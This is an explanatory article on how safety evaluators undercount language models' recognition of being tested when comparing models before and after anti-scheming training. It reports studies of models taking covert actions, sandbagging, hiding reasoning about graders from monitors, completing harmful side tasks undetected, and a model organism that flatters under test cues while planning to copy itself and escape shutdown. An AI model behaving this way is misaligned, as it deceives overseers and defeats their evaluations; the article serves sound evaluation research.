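# Undercounted evaluation awareness in before-and-after comparisons of safety training

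## What is being compared, and how recognition of a test goes uncounted

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, during a run, that it is facing a test and not real use. Safety evaluators care about it because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would elsewhere. They usually count it by reading the text the model writes while working towards its answer, so they miss any recognition the model doesn't mention. Safety training, the further training that developers give a model to make it honest, harmless or obedient to a set of rules, can change both how often the model recognises tests and how often it mentions doing so. The counts from before and after training can therefore be wrong by different amounts.

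### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the results of training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Models at the time did not scheme in any coherent, long-term way, so the researchers counted covert actions as a simpler proxy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

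Both models had already been through OpenAI's ordinary alignment training, so "before" means only before the anti-scheming training. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), written by a member of the research team, describes the steps. The team first ran the models on training tasks with a page of rules in the prompt, headed by a ban on covert action and strategic deception. It kept the runs in which the model acted properly and cited the rules in its reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text a model writes to itself before it answers or acts. It then fine-tuned the models on those runs without the rules in the prompt, which Hobbhahn concedes puts some pressure on the reasoning itself. Next, the team used reinforcement learning with rewards that depended only on actions. The training tasks were narrow. In each, the model could finish the job only by secretly breaking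 a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the conflict. Near-copies with an honest solution kept the models from learning to refuse everything.

The tests ranged much more widely, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments covering sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misreported facts and more. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Explicit reasoning about being in an evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

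Both counts were strict. Misbehaviour could be judged from the action alone, but about six people also spent days reading the traces of suspected cases, and they kept a case only if the model had written out its intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser rule would roughly double the rates. A model counted as recognising a test only if it wrote that this might be a test of alignment or honesty; a remark that the situation might be a simulation was not enough. Both rates therefore depend on what the models wrote. If the trained models wrote down fewer of their deceptive intentions, that would account for part of the fall in the misbehaviour rate. Hobbhahn applies his factor of two to every number alike, which suggests that this part is not large, but the factor is a rough figure from a talk.

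The researchers did not claim to have removed scheming. Rare serious failures remained, including runs in which the model cited the rules and then acted covertly. Apollo Research wrote that situational awareness, a broader term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, could explain part of the reduction. Experiments in which edits to o3's reasoning about evaluation changed its rate of covert action supported this explanation. Hobbhahn thought it very likely that awareness could not explain all of the reduction. Neither organisation's summary includes an estimate of how much it explains.

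OpenAI also tested the trained model on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. Deception fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a thirtyfold drop on the purpose-built tests. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement, but warns that the two measurements use different methods. The conversations also tested a different kind of deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, so the smaller improvement is at most weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

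If the recognition counts are accurate, awareness of being tested can explain only part of the improvement. Statements recognising the test appeared in 4.5% of the trained o3's runs. If all of those runs would have been misbehaviour without the recognition, the rate would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Recognition could account for more of the improvement only if the count missed some cases.

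### How evaluators count statements

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. A model can say it is being tested without acting on that, or act on it without saying so. In some runs of the anti-scheming study, the model correctly guessed the purpose of the test and still took the misaligned action.

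Evaluators now usually rely on an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to read a trace and return a label. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that is given only the reasoning, without the prompt, the final answer or the model's name. It answers yes or no on whether the model infers that the user means to evaluate it, and on whether the model remarks that the question looks like part of a test. It must support each yes with verbatim quotations. The judge flags a run for a sentence such as "this seems to be a test". The rate of verbalised recognition is the number of flagged runs divided by the number of runs the judge could label.

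A judge may read traces accurately and still miss most recognition. One author read 50 traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 47. The author accepted all 15 of the judge's negatives, so the three disagreements were all flags that the author would not have raised. But this check compares two readers of the same text, so it can't measure recognition that never reached the text. For that, an evaluator needs a reference standard, a second measurement good enough to stand in for the truth. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training a model to print a section sign when it recognises a test. Their model is a model organism, meaning that it was deliberately trained to have a known property so that researchers can check their measurements on it.

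Judges also produce false positives. One benchmark in the same work asks the model to assess whether another system's answer is safe, and ordinary reasoning about that task reads much like talk of being evaluated. The team had to add examples to the judge's instructions to distinguish the two. The measured rate also depends on how stated awareness is defined. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, Hobbhahn gives a rate of 54% under the strictest definition and 80% under the next strictest.

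### Sensitivity, false positives and the notation

Let T stand for training status, with T = 0 for the model before safety training and T = 1 for the model after it. The true share of test runs with recognition is a_T, and the flagged share is v_T. Two error rates connect them. Sensitivity, s_T, is the share of runs with true recognition that the count flags. The false-positive rate, f_T, is the share of runs without recognition that it flags anyway. Adding the correct flags to the mistaken ones gives

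v_T = s_T·a_T + f_T·(1 − a_T)

An evaluator observes only the left-hand side. In a hypothetical case where 5% of runs are flagged and there are no false positives, the true recognition rate is 5% if s = 1, 10% if s = 0.5, and 50% if s = 0.1. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the same flagged rate is consistent with no recognition at all. Donnelly and colleagues call published rates of verbalised recognition a lower bound on the true rate, which is right as long as false flags do not outnumber misses.

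The anti-scheming figures fit an equally wide range of changes in true recognition. Stated recognition in o3 almost doubled. Assuming no false positives, true recognition could have hardly changed if sensitivity doubled, or roughly quadrupled if sensitivity halved.

A falling rate of spontaneous mentions is no easier to interpret. In a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute, quoted by Donnelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. This suggests that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without saying so, but does not prove it, because the question itself may prompt recognition that did not occur during the run.

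The same ambiguity arose during one model's training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which shares two authors with the anti-scheming study, followed o3 from a late stage of its capability training to its release. It tracked reasoning about grading and oversight, a wider category than recognition of a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The authors say that o3 may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write this reasoning down, and that they are still working on a way to tell which.

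The remaining symbols describe behaviour.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m_T | Headline rate | Share of all test runs with misbehaviour; its fall, m_0 − m_1, is the apparent gain |
| r^U_T | Unaware rate | Misbehaviour rate in runs without recognition; its fall, r^U_0 − r^U_1, is the unaware gain |
| r^A_T | Aware rate | Misbehaviour rate in runs with recognition |
| d_T | Recognition effect | r^U_T − r^A_T; positive when recognition goes with less misbehaviour |
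| q_T | Filtered comparison | Misbehaviour rate after dropping the flagged runs |
| w_T | Hidden share | Share of unflagged runs in which the model did recognise the test |

For o3, m_0 is 13% and m_1 is 0.4%, an apparent gain of 12.6 percentage points. The unaware gain is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it covers only runs in which the model did not believe it was being tested. Computing it directly requires knowing which runs those were.

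### When the error differs between groups

*Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, calls misclassification non-differential when its probability is the same in the groups being compared, and differential when it is not. In a before-and-after comparison of safety training, the error is non-differential if s_0 = s_1 and f_0 = f_1. The concern here is differential undercounting, in which s_0 and s_1 differ.

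Even when the count is equally sensitive in both models, it can miss more runs in one than in the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the count catches half of all recognition in both models, and that training raises true recognition from 10% to 40% of runs. The count then misses recognition in 5% of runs before training and 20% after it. If sensitivity also differs between the models, that difference may widen the gap or close it.

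Small differences in detection between groups can bias a comparison. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations of studies that compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. There was almost no bias when detection was imperfect but equal in both groups and there were no false positives. With a sensitivity of 97.5% among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the estimated odds ratio (the measure of the vaccine's effect) was about 9% too high. With the two values swapped, it was about 4% too low. The sizes of these errors do not transfer to language models, because a vaccine study misclassifies the outcome, while the undercount concerns a third variable that lies between training and behaviour. But an evaluator still has to know which group has the higher sensitivity to determine even the direction of the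 error.

The error can depend on training status and, within a single model, on whether the run misbehaved. The classic human case is recall bias. *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a review of research on pesticides, illustrates it with patients who are more likely than healthy people to remember an earlier exposure. Similarly, a model might write "this looks like a test, so I should be honest" in the runs where it then behaves well, but not in the runs where it recognises the test and lies anyway. Dropping the flagged runs would then remove a disproportionate number of the well-behaved runs.

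The second kind of dependence is harder to correct. When the error varies with behaviour as well as training status, one sensitivity estimate per model is no longer enough. Each model needs separate estimates for misbehaving and well-behaved runs, and successful training leaves few misbehaving runs to estimate from. At o3's final misbehaviour rate of 0.4%, a thousand runs contain about four.

### The same problem in studies of people

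Psychologists knew of this problem long before language models existed, and they call it instrumentation. In the example given in Athabasca University's *Instrumentation*, a recording device gets better or worse at detecting a behaviour between two measurements, so the change in scores may come from the programme under study or from the device. The worst case is a programme that alters the instrument itself, which can happen whenever participants report on themselves. In 1979 the psychologist George Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to reduce dogmatism and found that self-reported dogmatism had gone up, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. As Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) recount in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard's team concluded that participants had changed the internal standard by which they judged themselves. This is called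 response shift, which Vanier and colleagues now define as any observed change that is not fully explained by change in the thing measured. A control group does not solve the problem, because only the treated group's standard changes, and Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that even true experiments can give invalid results for this reason. His remedy was to have participants rate their earlier selves again after the programme, using their new standard. In *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention*, an adjustment of this kind made the measured benefit larger, so response shift can hide a real gain as well as produce a false one. A trained model cannot re-rate its earlier self in this way, because it has no memory of the untrained model's runs, but evaluators can keep the untrained model and test it again whenever they like, which Howard could not do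 with his participants.

An LLM judge given the same instructions for both models can still miss recognition of a test more often in one than in the other, because training has changed the text it reads. For the anti-scheming study and any comparison built like it, the question is whether the apparent gain would survive such a difference. The tipping point is the smallest difference that would make the conclusion fail.

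## How training changes whether a model says it recognises a test

A model may write a thought down because it needs the written step to finish the task, or out of habit. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research draws on this distinction in its article *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought), and expects training that penalises certain reasoning to change mostly the habit. Recognising a test is a short thought that, unlike a long proof, probably doesn't need written steps. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the study of o3's training described above, also allow that a model may reason about graders without writing it out, even if its traces stay useful for catching much else. If so, sensitivity largely measures a writing habit, which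 training can change unintentionally.

### Training that brings rules and graders into the reasoning

Anti-scheming training probably makes models more likely to say so when they recognise a test, because they learned from runs whose reasoning cited the rules. A model that has learned to work out in writing which rule applies will often describe its situation first, and that description can easily include "this may be a test of honesty". This is inferred from how the models were trained, since the published rates can't distinguish between models recognising more tests and models mentioning more of the tests they recognise.

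Models can also start saying more often that they recognise a test without any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of its capability training, the reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that came before its safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test grew from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment scenarios. The rate of such statements stayed at zero on engineering tests, so o3 had not started making them everywhere. Longer reasoning does not explain the wider growth in talk of graders and oversight either, because in the log-falsification scenario such talk rose steadily while the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

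Some of the growth may reflect greater sensitivity to incentives rather than better recognition of tests. One scenario tells o3 outright that it is in an evaluation and then gives it a quiz. In one version, scoring above a threshold will block its deployment; in the other, scoring below the threshold will. Under a range of definitions of evaluation awareness, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a significant increase over training only in the first version, where the model has a reason to underperform deliberately. They take this as evidence that the reasoning responds to incentives. Because both prompts announce the evaluation, o3 presumably knew about it equally often in each version, but its mentions of the evaluation increased only where that knowledge could affect its choice. A count of such mentions may therefore catch most recognition in a scenario with a strong incentive but miss most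 of it in a scenario without one.

The rest of o3's training, which included its alignment training, had different effects across scenarios on how often the model reasoned about graders and oversight. In a task that asks for an impossible software fix, this reasoning fell slightly, from 62.1% of runs to 58.3%. In the quiz it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log-falsification scenario it almost disappeared, as described above. All three changes happened in one model over the same stretch of training. Whatever mixture of recognition and sensitivity explains them, an evaluator can't assume that a single ratio of s_1 to s_0 holds across a suite of tests.

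### How the definition and the vocabulary change the count

Schoen and Nitishinskaya call their wider category "metagaming" and define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested. In the five scenarios the researchers examined most closely, nearly all statements about being in an alignment test also counted as metagaming, and the few exceptions looked like grader errors.

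The choice between the two definitions can change a finding. On the engineering tests, an evaluator would have reported no change over o3's capability training under the narrow definition and a rise under the broad one. The broad definition is more sensitive because it catches recognition that the model expresses indirectly. It also flags runs in which the model expects monitoring but has not concluded that it is in a test, and those are false positives for a_T. Reading the traces by hand does not always show whether the model recognised a test. Late in capability training, o3 used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, and in some scenarios the researchers found it difficult to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

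Training changed o3's vocabulary too. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on but became more frequent, and they increasingly referred to something outside the story that observed or scored the model. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review. The model also wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five scenarios, usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. A judge that looks for ordinary phrases like "this seems to be a test" would miss a remark about the watchers, so new vocabulary can lower s_1 even when the trained model mentions tests as often as before. Adding the new words to the judge's instructions helps, but causes false positives when a scoreboard is part of the story.

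False positives alone can produce a large apparent rise. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, including two from the Olmo family, whose developers publish checkpoints from successive stages of training. They drew 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures a model to assert something it doesn't believe, and sampled three runs per prompt. Two versions of an LLM judge scored the runs. The strict version counted only reasoning tied to evaluation or observation, and was instructed to choose the lower category when in doubt. The loose version rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the response showed evaluation awareness.

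For the larger Olmo model, which has 32 billion parameters, the loose judge gave a positive score to 14.9% of runs at the base stage, before any further training on instructions or conversations, and to 59.8% at the final stage. The strict judge's figures were 0.9% and 6.1%. To find out why the judges disagreed, Heidari and colleagues read 80 responses from four reasoning models, choosing responses that the loose judge had scored high and the strict judge had scored zero. Only four of these responses explicitly referred to evaluation. Most of the rest were reasoning about a role or an instruction, such as how a shop manager could give customers the boss's false reason for a closure. Trained models write much more of this kind of reasoning than base models do. An evaluator with only the loose judge would have reported that recognition had quadrupled, although most of the change was probably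 in f_T.

### Stated and internal recognition in the Olmo checkpoints

The strict judge's scores are more believable, though they also need careful interpretation. A score of 1 meant weak or ambiguous evidence, 2 meant explicit recognition, and 3 meant the model said it was adapting its answer because of the evaluation. The table gives the percentage of 3,000 runs at each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses.

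| Model and stage | Weak or ambiguous | Explicit or adapting | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, base | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Olmo 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.57 | 0.17 | 3.73 |
| Olmo 7B, preference training | 2.27 | 0.23 | 2.50 |
| Olmo 7B, final reasoning stage | 3.03 | 0.20 | 3.23 |
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Olmo 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 3.30 | 0.07 | 3.37 |
| Olmo 32B, preference training | 3.70 | 0.13 | 3.83 |
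| Olmo 32B, final reasoning stage | 5.97 | 0.13 | 6.10 |

All the growth is in the weak category, which in the 32B model went from about 11 runs to about 179, while explicit statements fell from about 16 runs to 4. Heidari and colleagues examined 60 weak cases that the loose judge had scored high and found that about two-thirds did contain speculation about being tested. But in some of their examples the tester is a character in the story, such as a reporter who asks a spokesman to confirm a denial, so the speculation is not about an AI evaluation. The base checkpoint also ran without a reasoning mode, so it produced no deliberation, where such remarks would naturally appear. The rise from 0.9% to 6.1% therefore combines true statements, false positives and a change in the kind of text being judged. No human raters checked the judge, so the proportions are unknown.

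The same work also uses a linear probe, which does not depend on what the model writes. A linear probe is a direction in the space of a model's internal activations. This one was built from 16 pairs of prompts that matched except for framing, with one prompt in each pair suggesting real use and the other an evaluation. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two. The probe's score for a new prompt measures how far the model's activations at the end of that prompt lie towards the evaluation side. In the Olmo models, the probe already separated test prompts from ordinary user prompts at the base stage. It did so better after supervised fine-tuning, and then changed very little. The directions found at the three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 would mean the same direction).

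Even if the internal distinction stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning, the rise in statements from 3.4% to 6.1% in the 32B model doesn't establish that the model became readier to mention what it already knew, or that s_T rose, because the probe's accuracy is not a recognition rate. Heidari and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking is 1, and all six models exceeded 0.7 at their best layer.

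Two hypothetical models could both have an AUROC of 0.75 but recognise tests at different rates. In the first, half the test prompts score above every ordinary prompt and the other half are indistinguishable from ordinary prompts, so the recognition rate could be 50%. In the second, every test prompt scores slightly higher than it otherwise would, so the rate could be 100% or zero, depending on whether a slight shift in the activations counts as recognition. To turn scores into a rate, an evaluator has to choose a threshold and then show that the model does recognise the test in runs that score above it.

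The choice of threshold also may not carry over from one test to another. With scores averaged over the whole prompt, the probe for Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model separated the two kinds of prompt, but its sign was reversed on MASK compared with the benchmarks used for calibration. The main probe also reads the activations before the model starts writing, so it can't detect a suspicion that forms halfway through the reasoning.

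The probe and the judge barely agreed on individual prompts, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in absolute value in every model and at every layer. This is partly because the judge flagged only 6.1% of runs. At that rate, even a probe that ranked every flagged run above every unflagged one would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. Comparing the probe with random directions is more informative. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than the best from random directions, and in the other two it was only modestly higher. Reading the activations at the end of the response, after the model had written any statement, did not improve the agreement. The probe and the judge may be measuring different things, or the judge's few positives may be mostly noise. Either way, the Olmo results can't be used to determine how much of the growth in statements comes from each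 of a_T, s_T and f_T.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can also teach a model not to write that it recognises a test. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model's attempts, and if the grader can see the reasoning, any thought it penalises becomes less likely to appear. The model gets the same reward whether it stops having the thought or only stops writing it, and in the second case sensitivity falls. For this reason, some developers try to keep reasoning traces out of the grader's view. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, to clarify that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought.

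Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model that it gave only to selected partners in 2026, discloses an incident that "could have inadvertently influenced the ways in which it uses its reasoning" and that also affected other recent models. For details, the system card refers readers to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the process by which a measure stops being informative once training optimises for it. According to Redwood Research, that update says the reward function could see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, and the same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error was also present in 7.8% of episodes during the training of Opus 4.7.

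Redwood Research describes two earlier cases in which reasoning was exposed to grading pressure. One was an error that affected under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other, earlier still, involved Opus 4 and seems to have come from unclear priorities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's report of August 2026, also has a heading about this kind of exposure.

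The Mythos Preview system card describes the model's reasoning as generally legible and predictive of its actions. But among problems found late, it also lists oversights that put Anthropic at risk of overestimating how reliable the monitoring of reasoning traces is. Anthropic tested whether the traces might carry hidden information, for instance in word choice or list formatting. It trained the base model on original traces from an earlier checkpoint and, separately, on paraphrases of them. The two models did about equally well at mathematics, so the original wording probably held little hidden information that mattered there.

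But a model does not need to encode a thought if it can leave it out of its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the result does not mean Mythos Preview always writes down what would be useful to a monitor. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic analysed the model's internal activations and found evidence of reasoning about how a grader would score the work, none of which appeared in the written trace. Nobody has shown whether the accidental exposure caused this.

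The exposure may not have been the main cause. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training in effect discourages it. He does not think the accidents account for most of the difference. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between the space for reasoning and the answer, so habits they learn from rewards on their answers spread to the reasoning. The examples used to start a model off on reasoning may add to the effect if they show a model clearly relying on a thought it has not written. If Greenblatt is right, a developer that never exposes a trace to the grader can still lower sensitivity through ordinary training on answers. He includes no measurement of how often models say they recognise a test.

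In the AI Security Institute's comparison, Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned evaluation much less often than Opus 4.5 did, although it identified more evaluation contexts when asked. Both known errors affected Opus 4.6, whereas Anthropic had said it refrained from training on the reasoning of Opus 4.5. The exposure could have produced this pattern by lowering sensitivity, but so could many other differences between the two models. According to a passage from Anthropic's update, quoted by a reader beneath the Redwood Research article, the larger error was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science tasks. These are not obvious places for a model to learn to stop mentioning alignment tests, so any effect on such statements would have had to spread from other kinds of reasoning.

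Exposure can also affect a comparison from the start. Redwood Research points out that if a developer uses traces from an affected model to teach a later one how to reason, the later model may also be less likely to say that it recognises a test. Sensitivity would then be low at both T = 0 and T = 1, so the undercount would be large in both models but not necessarily differential.

### When behaviour no longer follows the reasoning

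In 2026, researchers used two model organisms to examine what happens to test-only behaviour when a model stops mentioning tests. They trained both models to leave remarks about being tested or deployed out of their reasoning, but applied no direct training pressure to their answers. The training data excluded the test-only behaviours and the main cues later used to suggest a test, so any change in behaviour would have to come from the models generalising what they had learned.

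The first organism was a version of Nemotron that added type hints, labels stating what kind of data a piece of code handles, when it believed it was being evaluated. Its cue was the name Wood Labs, which it had learned to associate with evaluation. With the cue present, the share of runs in which it mentioned evaluation fell from 22% before the training to about zero after it, and the share with type hints fell from 14% to 3%. Without the cue, the share with type hints fell from 6% to 1%, so the gap between runs with and without the cue shrank from eight percentage points to two. The drop in statements about evaluation seems to have tracked a real change, since the model also stopped acting as if it were being tested.

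The second organism, RogueQwen, has a hidden persona bent on its own survival, which it covers with extreme flattery when it suspects a test. Under test cues, the share of runs in which it made a statement about evaluation fell from 99% to 67% after two passes through the training data, while the share with flattery held at about 86–89%. Runs with flattery but no such statement grew from none to about 23% of runs. If flattery is taken as the sign of recognition, counting statements caught practically all recognition before the training and roughly three-quarters after it. Flattery is an imperfect sign, because it also rose from 10% to 29% of runs under plain, everyday questions.

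RogueQwen's reasoning became misleading in another way. The share of runs in which it planned to act on its hidden persona, for instance by copying itself elsewhere, rose from 8% to 25%, although the training had not targeted such plans. In one case the model treated an imminent shutdown as real and planned its escape, then answered with cheerful flattery. Among runs in which the model reasoned as if the situation were real, the share containing flattery rose from 19% to 69%. An evaluator who trusted the reasoning would have classified the model as unaware of the test in these runs and taken the flattery for ordinary behaviour.

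The researchers attribute the difference to RogueQwen's training. Its developers had trained it to flatter under test cues even with its reasoning switched off, which seems to have created a reflex that responds directly to the cue. It's debatable whether such a reflex counts as recognition. If it does, the training lowered s_T. If it doesn't, recognition itself may have fallen, and the runs without recognition still contain behaviour that appears mainly in tests. The unaware rate r^U_T would then be a poor guide to behaviour in real use, no matter how well an evaluator could sort the runs.

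The experiment has serious limits, most of which the researchers state. The two organisms differ in base model, behaviour and cue, so the experiment can't isolate the cause of the contrast. The training also damaged both models. The first failed to finish about 17% of its responses, up from 3%, and RogueQwen failed to finish 12.2%, up from 0.2%. The reported rates exclude these responses, which the researchers say does not affect the trends. A further round of training left more than half of RogueQwen's responses unfinished, and the researchers set that version aside. The judge sometimes misclassified the model's ordinary enthusiasm as flattery, in at most about 5% of cases.

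Both organisms also respond to narrow, artificial cues. RogueQwen's reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation only about 1% of the time when a prompt openly announced a capability evaluation. The researchers take no position on which organism is closer to a commercial model, since RogueQwen's reflex was trained in deliberately and the other organism's clean result may equally come from how it was built. The experiment does show that a fall in stated recognition is compatible with either outcome for behaviour.

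### Shorter reasoning

A model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a test. The same researchers tested the extreme case by switching off reasoning in both organisms before the additional training. Most statements about evaluation disappeared. In the first organism, the few that remained appeared in the answer, where a judge that reads only the reasoning would have missed them. Its type hints fell to the ordinary rate, although a more explicit cue still produced them in 15% of runs, compared with 6% without a cue. In RogueQwen, sensitivity fell close to zero, but the model still flattered in nearly all runs, as before.

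Safety training can have some effect without going that far. A model that learns to refuse a suspicious request at once may write a line or two where it used to write a page, and it could easily leave out a remark that the request looks staged. Evaluators can at least compare the length of the traces before and after training, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3.

However, comparing reasoning of equal length does not guarantee equal sensitivity. Anthropic ran a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. With more room to think, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, and the monitor caught them. Mythos Preview kept its written reasoning on the main task and completed the side task undetected in roughly 4–5% of runs, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. The models were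 told to avoid suspicion, and a side task is not the same as recognition of a test. Still, the longer reasoning revealed much less about the side task in Mythos Preview than in the two older models.

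## Measuring recognition that the model does not state

A reference standard for recognition has to work even when the model never mentions the test. In a before-and-after comparison, it must also work equally well on both models, which is harder because training that changes what a model writes can also change its activations and how it answers questions.

### Asking the model afterwards

The easiest method is to show the model a finished interaction and ask whether it was a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this. In the first, the researchers load a transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and add a message asking whether the interaction was an evaluation. In the second, they put two transcripts into one message in random order and ask which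 is more likely to come from an evaluation. The model writes a short explanation with each answer.

The test transcripts come from simulations in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model plays the user and makes up the tool results. The real transcripts come from Institute staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in their work. To count spontaneous mentions, the Institute uses an LLM judge to scan the reasoning and answers in the simulations, and people review what it flags.

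Asking the model after the run whether it suspected a test can prompt a suspicion it did not have at the time. The model also answers with the whole transcript available, including anything near the end that revealed the simulation. A model that did suspect a test may deny it.

Models may also be reacting to the task itself rather than to flaws in the simulation. When the Institute ran ordinary coding tasks through its simulator, no model could reliably tell the simulated transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Souly and colleagues point out that an unusual task might raise the same suspicion in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to how models behave in real use.

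Safety training can change a model's answers without changing what it recognises during runs. The model may admit to more suspicion because it was trained to be candid, or to less because it learned to avoid the subject. Training may also lower the threshold at which it calls something a test. An evaluator can check for this by also asking about real transcripts, because a model with a lower threshold will label more of them as tests. The pairwise question avoids the threshold problem because the model has to pick one of the two transcripts.

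### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

UK AISI's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is still the clearest sign that the undercount can differ between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 adds results and some details of the testing. UK AISI spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which it compared with two earlier models. It later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

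| Measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with a spontaneous mention of evaluation | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Single interactions recognised as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Pairs in which the model picked out the evaluation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Interactions in which the model refused a safety research task | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at distinguishing tests from real use but "is not consistently forthright about this awareness". Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are separate releases, not one model before and after a single training step, so the figures don't show that safety training caused the change. The figures also can't serve directly as error rates for the count, because the card gives percentages without the number of interactions behind them and doesn't report whether the model later identified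 the same interactions that contained a mention.

Much of the rise from 12.5% to 45.5% may come from a lower threshold for answering "evaluation", since Opus 4.6 was only eight percentage points better than Opus 4.5 at picking the evaluation out of a pair. For a rough calculation, suppose that each model scores every transcript on how test-like it looks and answers "evaluation" above some threshold, and that the scores for real and simulated transcripts follow normal curves of equal width. The pairwise results then determine how far apart the curves are, and the single-interaction results determine the threshold. On these assumptions, Opus 4.5 would mistake about 2% of real interactions for evaluations and Opus 4.6 about 10%. If Opus 4.6 had made this mistake as rarely as Opus 4.5, it would have recognised about 22% of the evaluations instead of 45.5%. The card does not include the actual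 rate of mistakes on real interactions, which would be the obvious check.

Writing style may have helped the Opus models too. In the case study by Souly and colleagues, all the real transcripts contained the work of Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones contained the work of whichever model was answering. When Sonnet 4.5 answered, both kinds contained its own work, but an Opus model could have told them apart by style. If the Institute used the same real transcripts for Opus 4.6, some of its 80% may come from differences in style rather than from recognising tests.

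The count of mentions also depends on how a conversation's branches are treated. The model that plays the user can roll a conversation back and try a different approach, which creates a new branch. It often does so after a refusal or a remark about being tested. Souly and colleagues distinguish between mentions in the last branch, mentions in any branch, and the average over branches, but the card does not specify which produced the 2.3%. Opus 4.6 refused much less often, so it probably went through fewer branches. If the figure counts a mention in any branch, the model had fewer chances to make one.

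Rates of mention also vary widely with the test. In the card, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of being tested in 11.4% of interactions. In the case study, it did so in 26.5% without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, saw so much stated awareness that it declined to give a formal assessment. The 2.3% figure therefore applies only to Opus 4.6 in one set of scenarios.

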